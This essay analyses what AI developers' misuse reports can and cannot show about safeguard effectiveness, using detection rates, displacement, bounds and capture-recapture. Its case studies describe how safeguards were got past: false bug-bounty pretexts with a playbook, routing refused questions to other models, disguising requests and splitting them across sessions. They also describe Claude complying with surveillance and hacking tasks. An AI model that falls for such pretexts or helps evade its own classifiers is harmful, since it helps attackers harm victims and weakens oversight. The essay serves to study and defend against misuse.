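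In the same example, if safeguards prevented 90% of the misuse that would otherwise occur on the new models, the expected number of cases would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the chance of seeing none would be about 82%. Zero cases would then be roughly six times as likely with effective safeguards as with useless ones. This is moderate evidence that something reduced misuse of the new models, but it doesn't distinguish safeguards from other causes that would reduce misuse as much, such as the models' price or attackers' satisfaction with Opus.

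The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but several criminals may buy access from the same reseller. If that reseller does not offer Fable, none of their cases will involve it.

### The five biology cases

Anthropic also uses dedicated classifiers in biology, and there it did publish what they blocked. Its report describes five researchers or groups whose work could have served either medicine or weapons. All of them got around Anthropic's regional restrictions or hid who they were. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not claim that they meant harm. Klein called the judgement "incredibly nuanced", according to The Next Web.

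| Subject | What the user wanted | What the classifiers did | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for research that could make the virus more dangerous | Blocked every exchange linked to the request | Later, editing of related research papers |
| Bird flu | Help planning and analysing research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of mostly clerical help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
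| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application on how the viruses evade immunity | Did not block it, because the work aimed to weaken a virus | A complete draft from Opus 5 in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom components and software to design new ones | Very little | Most of the work |
| Toxins | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Very little | Most of the work, including progress reports that hid which toxins were involved |

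The classifiers worked best on the first two projects, which were close to what Anthropic had built them to stop. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with models from its weakest class, and Anthropic judged their help much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. This supports the idea that safeguards can push people to less capable models, though Anthropic did not publish the requests that the stronger models had blocked.

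The chikungunya case shows how people can work around refusals and bans. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developer then wrote an automated test that failed if a forbidden biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

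From then on, Anthropic would have seen fewer dangerous questions from this platform even though the scientists were still asking them. Hackers could likewise switch from Fable to Opus or another company's product. An absence of Fable cases would then mean that the safeguards had protected Fable, but not that the hackers had stopped. The switch still helps victims if the other model is much weaker, as it was in the bird flu case, but it helps very little if that model is nearly as good.

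Anthropic designed the classifier to keep beginners from recreating known biological weapons, so it did not block the venom and toxin projects, in which trained scientists were working on new compounds that might become painkillers. The orthopoxvirus application got through because its stated aim was to make a virus less harmful, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. No classifier can reliably tell from such requests what the scientist intends. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

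None of the five cases is known to have harmed anyone, and they are a small selection. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Why the model's exact name matters

Developers rarely name the exact model that someone misused. Anthropic's September report does so only in some of the biology and distillation cases, and its hacking cases give only the model family. OpenAI's hacking cases don't give even the family. Google named exact versions mainly when the version names appeared in the malware.

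A family name such as "Opus" is not enough to compare generations. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 all appear in the September report, and they differ in both ability and safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer reports 15 cases on "Opus", of which 12 involved an old version and 3 a new one. If the new version handled a fifth of the traffic and the old one handled the rest, people misused both at the same rate. Readers need the number of cases and the amount of use for each version, and they usually get neither.

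Developers know which of their models were misused. Anthropic could not have ruled out Fable in its hacking cases without checking which models the hackers had used. It may be reluctant to tell criminals which version is easiest to misuse, and Zhipu's move to Opus 4.6 shows that people do look for the model that best suits their purpose. But it could still publish misuse figures for versions it has withdrawn, such as Sonnet 4.

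Even a model's exact name might not identify the safeguards someone faced when misusing it, because Anthropic changes them without renaming the model. Fable 5 got a new cyber classifier around its return on 1 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mainly to stop the system from blocking ordinary health questions.

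Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, changed the conditions again. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users can now ask Fable to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Eligible customers can also use it with zero data retention until Anthropic introduces a new monitoring system that keeps the data under the customer's control. The September report covers activity only to the end of August, so its finding about Fable does not apply to use under these looser rules.

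## Why published cases do not give a success rate

The hacktivist's 14 break-ins and the absence of attacks with Fable are both counts of what Anthropic found and chose to publish. The number of successful attacks that end up in misuse reports depends on four things:

published successes = attempts × success rate × detection rate × publication rate

As before, attempts include those that nobody noticed, and one can measure the success rate at any of the four levels. In the formula, the detection rate is the share of successful attempts that the company notices, which may differ from the share of failed attempts it notices. The publication rate is the share of detected successes that the company describes in public.

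Outsiders know only the number of published successes, and that number depends on what they count as one success. The developer can also count the cases it detected, so it could work out what share of them it publishes, and it can see from its logs which of the detected users got help from the model. But it doesn't know how many attempts it missed, so it can only guess at the total number of attempts, the detection rate and the success rate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published platform-wide figures for any of these three or for the share of detected cases they publish.

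### Three invented years

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe one company in a starting year and in two possible later years.

| | Starting year | Better safeguards, more attackers | Worse safeguards, better hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Successful attempts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Detection rate | 5% | 10% | 1.25% |
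| Detected successes | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| Publication rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Published successes | 10 | 40 | 5 |

Two hypothetical companies each publish 10 misuse cases in a year. At the first, safeguards then improve but the number of attackers grows, and published cases rise to 40 a year even though the success rate halves. At the second, safeguards get worse and attackers get better at hiding, and published cases fall to 5 a year even though the success rate doubles. Both companies end up with the same number of successful attacks, twice as many as at the start.

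Rearranging the formula gives the change in the success rate between two years:

change in success rate = change in published successes ÷ (change in attempts × change in detection rate × change in publication rate)

Each change is a multiple of the earlier year's value. For the company with more attackers, the success rate changed by a factor of 4 ÷ (4 × 2 × 1) = 0.5. For the one whose attackers hide better, it changed by a factor of 0.5 ÷ (1 × 0.25 × 1) = 2. Inferring a trend in the success rate therefore requires knowing how the other three factors changed. If each of them could have doubled or halved without outsiders noticing, an estimate that treats them as constant could be eight times too high or too low.

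Dividing published successes by all published cases doesn't give the true success rate either. Suppose that in the starting year the company also detects 400 of the 8,000 failed attempts (5%), but publishes only two of them because failures are less interesting. Readers would then see 10 successes in 12 cases, an apparent success rate of 83%, when the true rate is 20%. This kind of selection could easily explain why all five hacking groups in the earlier table of Anthropic's September 2026 cases harmed at least one organisation.

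### Which attempts a company notices

Openly harmful requests are relatively easy to catch, because the words that make the model refuse can also trigger a classifier. Many requests that would help an attacker contain no such words. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that hackers most often use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

Anthropic described several operations of this kind in September. Two units linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies asked Claude for help with surveillance. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build the software. One result was a Firefox extension that collected people's social media identities while posing as a prayer-times utility. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers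 and draft requests for quotes. Each request was ordinary, and he explained only in briefings to his director that the aim was to get round European trade controls.

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as single people. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026, and at least 25,000 people talked to them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play setup, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to chat with software the studio had advertised as human.

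If refused requests are easier to notice than fulfilled ones, the success rate among detected attempts will be lower than the true rate at level 1. Anthropic found all three of these operations, so investigators can sometimes recognise misuse from its context. But users also learn from refusals what to avoid. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software hid the code's purpose and split the work over many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. A stricter model could therefore lower the detection rate if the users who stay respond by disguising what they want.

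Careful people are also harder to catch because they can hide their intent and identity. Anthropic wrote in its discussion of biology that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones can make their requests look beneficial. In its Iranian propaganda cases, the operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but carelessly and repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude.

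Google's best evidence has also depended on operators' mistakes. The operators of exploit_agent and a system called Recon each left a server open to the internet. According to Help Net Security, Recon managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Nobody can tell from these two finds how many similar systems run on secured servers.

Published cases probably also overrepresent fast, automated attacks, because defenders are more likely to notice them. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that current AI attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code. NTN24 adds that Google's analysts expect attacks to become stealthier as models improve. If they are right, the detection rate could fall while attackers become more capable, as in the right-hand column of the invented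 table.

### Which cases a company publishes

When a company chooses its "most notable and novel" cases, as Anthropic did in September, a technique may disappear from its reports because it has become common. Anthropic compared the dating apps to a 2025 case in which a Telegram bot wrote messages for romance scammers. It found no new misuse technique in the dating-app case, which stood out for its size and its use of several companies' models. Anthropic would probably not have included a second Telegram bot. The standard for inclusion therefore rises over time, so published cases can grow more serious even if the typical case does not.

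A growing user base has a similar effect. Suppose one in every 1,000 attempts ends with a break-in at a government agency. A company with 1,000 attempts will have about one such case to report, and a company with 10,000 will have about ten. If each publishes its five worst cases, the larger company's report will contain only government break-ins, although the success rate is the same at both. Even the study of 832 banned accounts, which was much less selective, included only accounts whose activity Guru and colleagues could describe in enough detail.

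Companies also change what they look for. Anthropic's September report has six cases about conventional weapons, a category it had not reported before. The company had recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Some of the increase from zero to six presumably reflects new misuse, since a Russian group began work on its attack drones only in May 2026. But engineers could have asked Claude about guidance systems in 2025 without anyone writing a case study.

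A developer's rules affect how many cases of misuse it counts. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for getting around its regional restrictions. A scientist in a supported country could have asked Claude the same questions without breaking that rule, and Anthropic might never have counted them as misuse.

Commercial interests give companies a reason to publish some cases over others, though they don't make the findings false. A company looks vigilant when it announces that it has caught a spy, and one that sells security products benefits when threats seem frightening. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the November findings alongside one of Google's own security products. Anthropic also has an interest in publishing its distillation cases, in which it accuses competitors of copying its models.

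Companies have a reason to leave failures out of their reports, because customers and regulators may hold those failures against them. Anthropic has still admitted quite a lot. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Readers can't tell how many other failures companies left out to avoid embarrassment.

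These interests may also change from one report to the next. A company has more reason to publish dramatic cases when it is about to launch a security product or argue for a new law, so it is doubtful that the bias stays the same over time.

### When attackers move elsewhere

A company's record can also improve because attackers have left. This is displacement, and the evidence for it differs by route.

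Some people misuse more than one company's models. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Anthropic did not explain whether this person had switched to Claude after a ban or had used both companies' models all along. The chikungunya platform is clearer evidence, since its developer sent questions to a competitor because Claude refused them.

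Switching between companies' models can be very easy. Help Net Security describes a Chinese espionage group that used a program called CC Switch to send its requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a refusal or a ban, such a group may have to do little more than change a setting. The dating-app studio also used several companies' models, but it gave them different jobs, such as editing profile pictures, so its case is not evidence that blocked users move to another company's model.

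Stolen access is a second route. In one version, which Google calls "LLMjacking", criminals break into an organisation's cloud account and use the AI models it pays for. Mandiant handled several such incidents in 2026. NTN24 reports that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Criminals also resell this kind of access through underground proxy services, according to Hindustan Times.

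Price may be a bigger cause of this theft than safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group called the cost of premium models and computing power one of the chief barriers for attackers, so many thieves may steal access to avoid paying for it. The distillation cases are better evidence that people move because a company blocked them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the traffic quickly shifted to another pool. Anthropic could still see the traffic there, but could not have if it had moved to another company's model.

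Once attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see how they use it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build an interception platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's part in the design work but did not affect the platform. A Chinese defence researcher connected software for targeting air defences to a self-hosted model while still using Claude to improve the software.

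These two cases show that people with dangerous aims already run local models. They are weaker evidence that safeguards drove anyone away from Claude, because an intelligence service has good reason to keep citizens' phone records off an American company's servers regardless of the model's safeguards.

Displacement, where safeguards push attackers to other models, can make the success rate on one company's model misleading. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 attackers use the company's model and 200 of them (20%) succeed. The company then improves its safeguards, and 600 attackers leave for an open-weight model that never refuses, where 180 of them (30%) succeed. Of the 400 who stay, 40 (10%) succeed. The success rate on the company's model has halved, but total successes have risen from 200 to 220.

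Attackers' successes with the company's model fall from 200 to 40 and their success rate halves, so the company can truthfully report a large improvement. But the attackers who switched to the open-weight model have 180 successes, so the total rises from 200 to 220. If the open-weight model were much weaker and only 10% of those attackers succeeded with it, the total would fall to 100.

Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to hope that safeguards do not simply move misuse elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. Displacement appeared in only about a quarter of the observations. About as often, crime also fell in nearby places that the measures did not cover. Displacement may be more common among people who misuse AI, however, because changing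 models is probably easier than most of the changes a burglar would have to make.

### What selection leaves intact

Publishing only selected cases distorts how common something appears, but one case with good evidence is still enough to prove that it is possible. The dating apps prove that a small studio can have software hold deceptive conversations with 25,000 people in two weeks. That remains true even though Anthropic chose the case for its size and other studios may have tried and failed.

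The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours was asking Claude why the test had failed. This case proves that a model can help such a group reach a field test, but it is not evidence that the group could build a working weapon with that help.

A first occurrence also gives a date by which attackers had a capability. exploit_agent shows that by November 2026 attackers could automate the whole process from a published software fix to a running exploit. This is only a lower bound on their abilities, since someone may have done it earlier unnoticed.

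In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had "not yet observed" a fully autonomous attack. Its analysts could also draw on Mandiant's investigations, so this statement was more informative than a similar one from a company that could see only its own users.

Repeated judgements by the same team can be more informative than any one of its reports. A team that overestimates threats by a similar amount each time will still notice a change, so the difference between Google Threat Intelligence Group's answers in September and November is some evidence of a real shift.

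Even this would not reveal a change in the success rate, because twice as many successes could come from twice as many attackers. Potential victims may not care whether the success rate or the number of attackers rose, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone judging safeguards.

Findings that go against a company's interests also deserve extra weight. Google sells security services and could gain from alarming its customers, but it reported in May 2026 that AI had created no breakthrough in influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group added that it had not found in circulation any of the material that propagandists made with Gemini.

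### The dark figure

Criminologists, who have worked with a similar problem for much longer, call crime that never enters official records the "dark figure". Victims may not report an offence, and the police may not record a reported one. A rise in recorded crime can therefore mean more crime, more reporting or better record-keeping.

In England and Wales, for example, the police inspectorate estimated in 2014 that forces were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Forces improved their record-keeping, and recorded violence rose steeply over the next few years. The national crime survey, which asks a sample of the public about their experiences as victims, showed no comparable rise. The increase in police records was largely due to better recording.

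AI misuse has no good equivalent of the crime survey. Someone who loses money to a phishing email may know she was scammed, but she can't tell whether a model wrote the email, or which one. At level 1 there may be no victim to survey, because the model has given harmful help that nobody has used yet. Comparing overlapping lists of cases from different companies can give a rough estimate of how many cases they all missed, but only with strong assumptions about how each company compiled its list.

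### How much the data can show without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed methods for calculating what incomplete data can establish without assumptions about the missing part. These methods usually give a range, or "bounds", instead of a single estimate.

If the company in the invented starting year is equally likely to detect failures and successes, it detects 500 of the 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeeded. It does not know whether any of the other 9,500 succeeded. If they all failed, the true success rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. If they all succeeded, it is 9,600 out of 10,000, or 96%. Without further assumptions, the company can conclude only that the rate is between 1% and 96%.

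The width of this range always equals the share of attempts that the company missed. Outsiders are worse off because they know neither the 10,000 nor the 500. From ten published successes, they can conclude that at least ten attempts succeeded, which sets a minimum for the amount of harm but puts almost no limit on the success rate.

Trends are just as hard to establish. Suppose the success rate among the attempts a company detects falls from 20% one year to 10% the next. To prove that the overall rate also fell, the company would have to detect about 91% of attempts in both years. The first year's overall rate would be lowest if every missed attempt failed, at 0.91 × 20%, or about 18.2%. The second year's would be highest if every missed attempt succeeded, at 0.91 × 10% plus the 9% missed, or about 18.1%. With a lower detection rate, the two ranges overlap, and the overall rate could have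 risen.

Assumptions can narrow the range. It seems reasonable to assume that, at level 1, undetected attempts succeed at least as often as detected ones, because refused requests are easier to notice. One could also assume that they succeed at most twice, or at most three times, as often. The next table applies these assumptions to the starting year and to the year with better safeguards and more attackers.

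| Assumption about undetected attempts | Starting year | Year with better safeguards | Did the success rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% to 96% | 1% to 91% | Unknown |
| Between one and two times as successful as detected attempts | 20% to 39% | 10% to 19% | Yes |
| Between one and three times as successful | 20% to 58% | 10% to 28% | Unknown |

The conclusion depends entirely on whether the limit is two or three, and the misuse reports don't settle that. Their most relevant figure is for the Iranian group GTG-30006, which got one in ten of its openly malicious requests through. Anthropic gave no matching figure for the group's disguised requests, but if nearly all of them got through, they succeeded almost ten times as often as the open ones, so both limits could be too low.

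Manski's general warning is that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. A company could replace some of these assumptions with data by having reviewers check a random sample of ordinary conversations for misuse that its systems missed. But if one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, reviewers would have to read a million to find about 100 cases, and almost everyone whose conversations they read would have done nothing wrong.

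## Checking the reports against outside evidence

A developer can't count the misuse it failed to notice, but outsiders sometimes find it. A messaging company may spot a scam among its users, or a security firm may come across a hacker's files. Google gets some of this evidence from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on tips. When an outsider finds a case involving ChatGPT or Claude, it helps to know whether the developer had already found it, and when.

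### Tips about a scam network and a radio station

OpenAI started investigating the Poipet scam network because of a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp was well placed to notice the network because the scammers contacted some of their targets there, while many of their requests to ChatGPT were for translations. OpenAI did not say when it received the lead or when it banned the accounts. Readers also can't tell how much longer OpenAI would have taken to notice the network without the lead.

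Anthropic's section on influence operations is more informative because it explains how the company found each of its nine cases. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through outside tips. One tip came from OpenAI and concerned the Kenyan tweets. The other came from INPACT and All Eyes On Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, and led Anthropic to the Russian-speaking actor behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic.

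That radio operation had the highest Breakout Scale rating of the nine, so Anthropic needed outside help to find the operation that spread furthest. One case is too few to show a pattern, but Anthropic plausibly needed the help because it sees propaganda being written and planned but, as it acknowledges, can't see what happens once an operation goes live. Much of this actor's work was also scripts, job descriptions and staff contracts for a real radio station, which are hard to recognise as propaganda without knowing who owns the station.

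Anthropic did not date the tip or the ban. Outsiders can only flag operations they know about and have some reason to connect with Claude, so two tips in nine cases doesn't mean that Anthropic misses 22% of influence operations. For the hacking cases in the same report, Anthropic does not even say whether the lead came from inside or outside the company.

Outside work can also support a case that it did not prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for the surveillance company S2T. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure makes Anthropic's account of the platform's purpose more credible, but it cannot show whether anyone used the platform against real people.

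### Microsoft and the hotel hackers

The best outside confirmation of a hacking case in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes from Microsoft (2026), which investigated the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-2945 and Anthropic calls them GTG-20006, but the technical details match. Microsoft found malware that appeared on victims' computers as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". Both companies also describe programs that block updates to a computer's security software.

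Microsoft had its own evidence that the group used AI. One of the programs, which stole passwords and login cookies, contained comments explaining why the author had chosen each method of avoiding Microsoft's detection. Microsoft thought a model might have written the program, but as in Google's zero-day case, the comments do not show which one.

Microsoft's findings make it very likely that the hotel attacks happened much as Anthropic described them. They are weaker evidence about what Anthropic missed. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so Anthropic must have known something about the group by 31 July 2026. None of the three companies has said who noticed the hackers first, and Microsoft did not say whether the hackers used ChatGPT. ReliaQuest, a security firm, described part of the campaign on 23 July, more than a month before Anthropic did.

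### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In early 2026 Gambit Security, a small Israeli start-up, found a large attack that Anthropic does not appear to have known about. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit was looking for traces that hackers had left in public when it found one hacker's long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government networks. Gambit said he had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records.

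The conversations show how the hacker got past Claude's refusals. He claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which organisations pay people to find flaws in their systems. Claude became suspicious when he added rules about deleting logs, and replied that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". He then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook to follow. Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests.

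Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Its published comments gave no dates. Anthropic probably learned of the campaign from Gambit, because if it had already caught the hacker, it would have had good reason to say so.

The first reports said the attacks lasted about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, which also draws on Gambit's later technical report, says they continued until mid-February, so the hacker may have had Claude's help for around seven weeks. By comparison, Anthropic said it detected GTG-1002 within two weeks.

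OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with Gambit's. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its models had refused them. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised him on moving through networks, choosing credentials and estimating the risk of detection. Both could be right if OpenAI was describing only the requests that its systems recognised as harmful, but its statement would then leave out the help that mattered to the hacker.

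Live Science identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, months before GPT-5. OpenAI's own accounts of hacking cases have not identified the model that precisely. Recovered files can therefore show which model an attacker used when the developer's report does not.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts the Mexican breach with GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's monitoring had detected. In Mexico, investigators had the hacker's files. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos also found that the hacker had used Claude to plan and build tools, and OpenAI's models for analysis.

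Gambit had asked Dragos to help, so the two analyses are not fully independent. Some of the alleged victims also dispute the breach. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied that its networks were affected, and the tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, according to ThePrint. The access logs are weak evidence, since the hacker wanted to delete them and may have used valid credentials.

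Gambit also had an interest in a dramatic story, because it published the research as it announced $61 million in funding. Its figure of 195 million taxpayer records is above Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so if the figure is correct, the records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. The evidence that Claude helped with the attack (level 1) is strong, and the evidence of stolen data (level 3) is fairly strong, but the amount of harm is uncertain.

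Anthropic's September report covers the months when the breach took place but does not include it among its hacking cases. Anthropic may have left it out because Gambit had already made it public. Someone who relied on Anthropic's report alone would not know about one of the largest thefts linked to Claude.

### Estimating what nobody found

If a developer and outsiders each compile a list of operations, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many operations both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

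Suppose a developer finds 60 operations in a year, outsiders find 20, and five are on both lists. The developer found five of the outsiders' 20, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding all the others, then its 60 operations are also a quarter of the total:

60 × 20 ÷ 5 = 240

| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer found it | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Developer missed it | 15 | 165 | 180 |
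| Total | 20 | 220 | 240 |

The two lists contain 75 different operations, so the estimate implies that another 165 are on neither list. Governments have used a more elaborate version of this method to estimate hidden crimes. In 2014 the British Home Office published an estimate that the United Kingdom had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, based on overlapping lists from the police, charities and other bodies that together contained 2,744 victims.

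The simple formula assumes that being on one list does not make an operation more or less likely to be on the other. Tips break this assumption. Suppose the outsiders tell the developer about five of the 15 operations that it missed. The developer's list grows to 65 and the overlap grows to 10:

65 × 20 ÷ 10 = 130

The estimate has almost halved, even though the number of operations hasn't changed. The developer now appears to find half of all operations instead of a quarter.

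The Poipet network and the Central African operation would each be on two lists because of a tip, and the Mexican breach probably would be too. A researcher could correct for this by counting only operations the developer had found before anyone told it about them. In the example, this brings the estimate back to 240. However, the researcher would need to know when the developer first noticed each operation, and the companies did not publish this for any of these cases.

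Secretive actors are a bigger problem. If the 240 operations are all run by fairly careless people, there could be another 760 run by people who hide their intentions from the developer and leave nothing for outsiders to find. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 240, but the true total would be 1,000. Capture-recapture can estimate how many operations went unnoticed by chance, but not how many had almost no chance of being noticed. Gambit found the Mexican campaign because the hacker had left his conversations where researchers could read them. A more careful hacker might have escaped both Gambit and Anthropic.

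Other errors make the estimate too high. If the developer bans some operations before they do anything in public, outsiders cannot find them. In the original example, if early bans hide two of the five shared operations, the outsiders find only 18 operations, three of which are also on the developer's list, and the estimate rises to 360.

Researchers may also not realise that two entries describe the same operation. If they miss one of the five matches, the estimate rises from 240 to 300. This could easily happen with AI misuse, because companies give the same group different names. Microsoft's Storm-2945 and Anthropic's GTG-20006 are easy to match only because Anthropic mentioned Microsoft's report. Locations can also be unreliable. OpenAI's page places the WhatsApp-led scam network in or around Poipet, on the Thai border, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT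 to run scams* places it in Preah Sihanouk, a province on the coast.

The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. By chance alone, the two lists could have shared three operations, which would make the estimate 400, or seven, which would make it about 170.

For AI misuse, tips and secrecy are probably the most serious of these problems, so it is safest to treat such an estimate as a rough minimum. Nobody could calculate even that from the published cases, because the developers do not release full lists or say which operations they found by themselves.

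### Incident databases and the International AI Safety Report

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for finding cases, but they can't provide an independent second list to check developers against, because many of their entries on AI-assisted hacking will be there only because a developer published them. The reports supporting an entry can also share a single source. The AI Incident Database lists two for the Mexican breach, but one comes from Gambit's own website and the other is a news story about Gambit's research.

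The databases also count incidents differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents that has at least two entries for the Mexican campaign. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) covers the data theft, and *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) covers the attack in Monterrey, where the hacker also tried to reach the systems that control the utility's equipment. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the campaign, which lists the utility among the victims. Someone comparing the two databases' totals would have to merge the OECD's entries first.

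The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in its February 2026 edition that criminals and state-linked hackers were actively using general-purpose AI. It described AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented but found little systematic data on how common or serious they were. It also judged that AI was being used to manipulate people, but not yet widely.

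Bengio and his colleagues' overall judgement is valuable because they had no product to defend and considered laboratory studies and other research that developers' misuse reports leave out. But for real attacks they relied partly on the developers' own accounts, including Anthropic's description of GTG-1002, so their report cannot independently confirm that case. The report also did not give a success rate or estimate how much misuse developers had missed.

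### What the law requires developers to report

Laws could in principle produce better figures, because governments can demand information that companies would rather not publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

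The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, its learned parameters, without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

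Most misuse could fall only under the second of these, which has a very high threshold. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The Mexican breach would almost certainly not qualify, since a person directed it and nobody is known to have been hurt. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified either.

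The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

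That last category could matter for misuse. The hacktivist GTG-50029 stole records of people's political opinions, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. It is less clear whether a theft by a user counts as an incident involving the model, particularly when the hacker also used another company's model. A developer could reasonably argue that its product did not malfunction.

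Neither law requires developers to report how many people tried to misuse a model, how many requests it refused or how many attempts succeeded. The laws also do not solve the problem of undetected misuse, because developers can report only the incidents they know about. For example, a company that had not heard from Gambit would have had nothing to report about Mexico.

The public may not learn much from the incidents that developers do report. California exempts the individual reports from its public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, which could at least show whether the number of very serious incidents is rising. Because the threshold is so high, that number may be zero in most years, even if people often use the models for phishing, mailbox theft and extortion.
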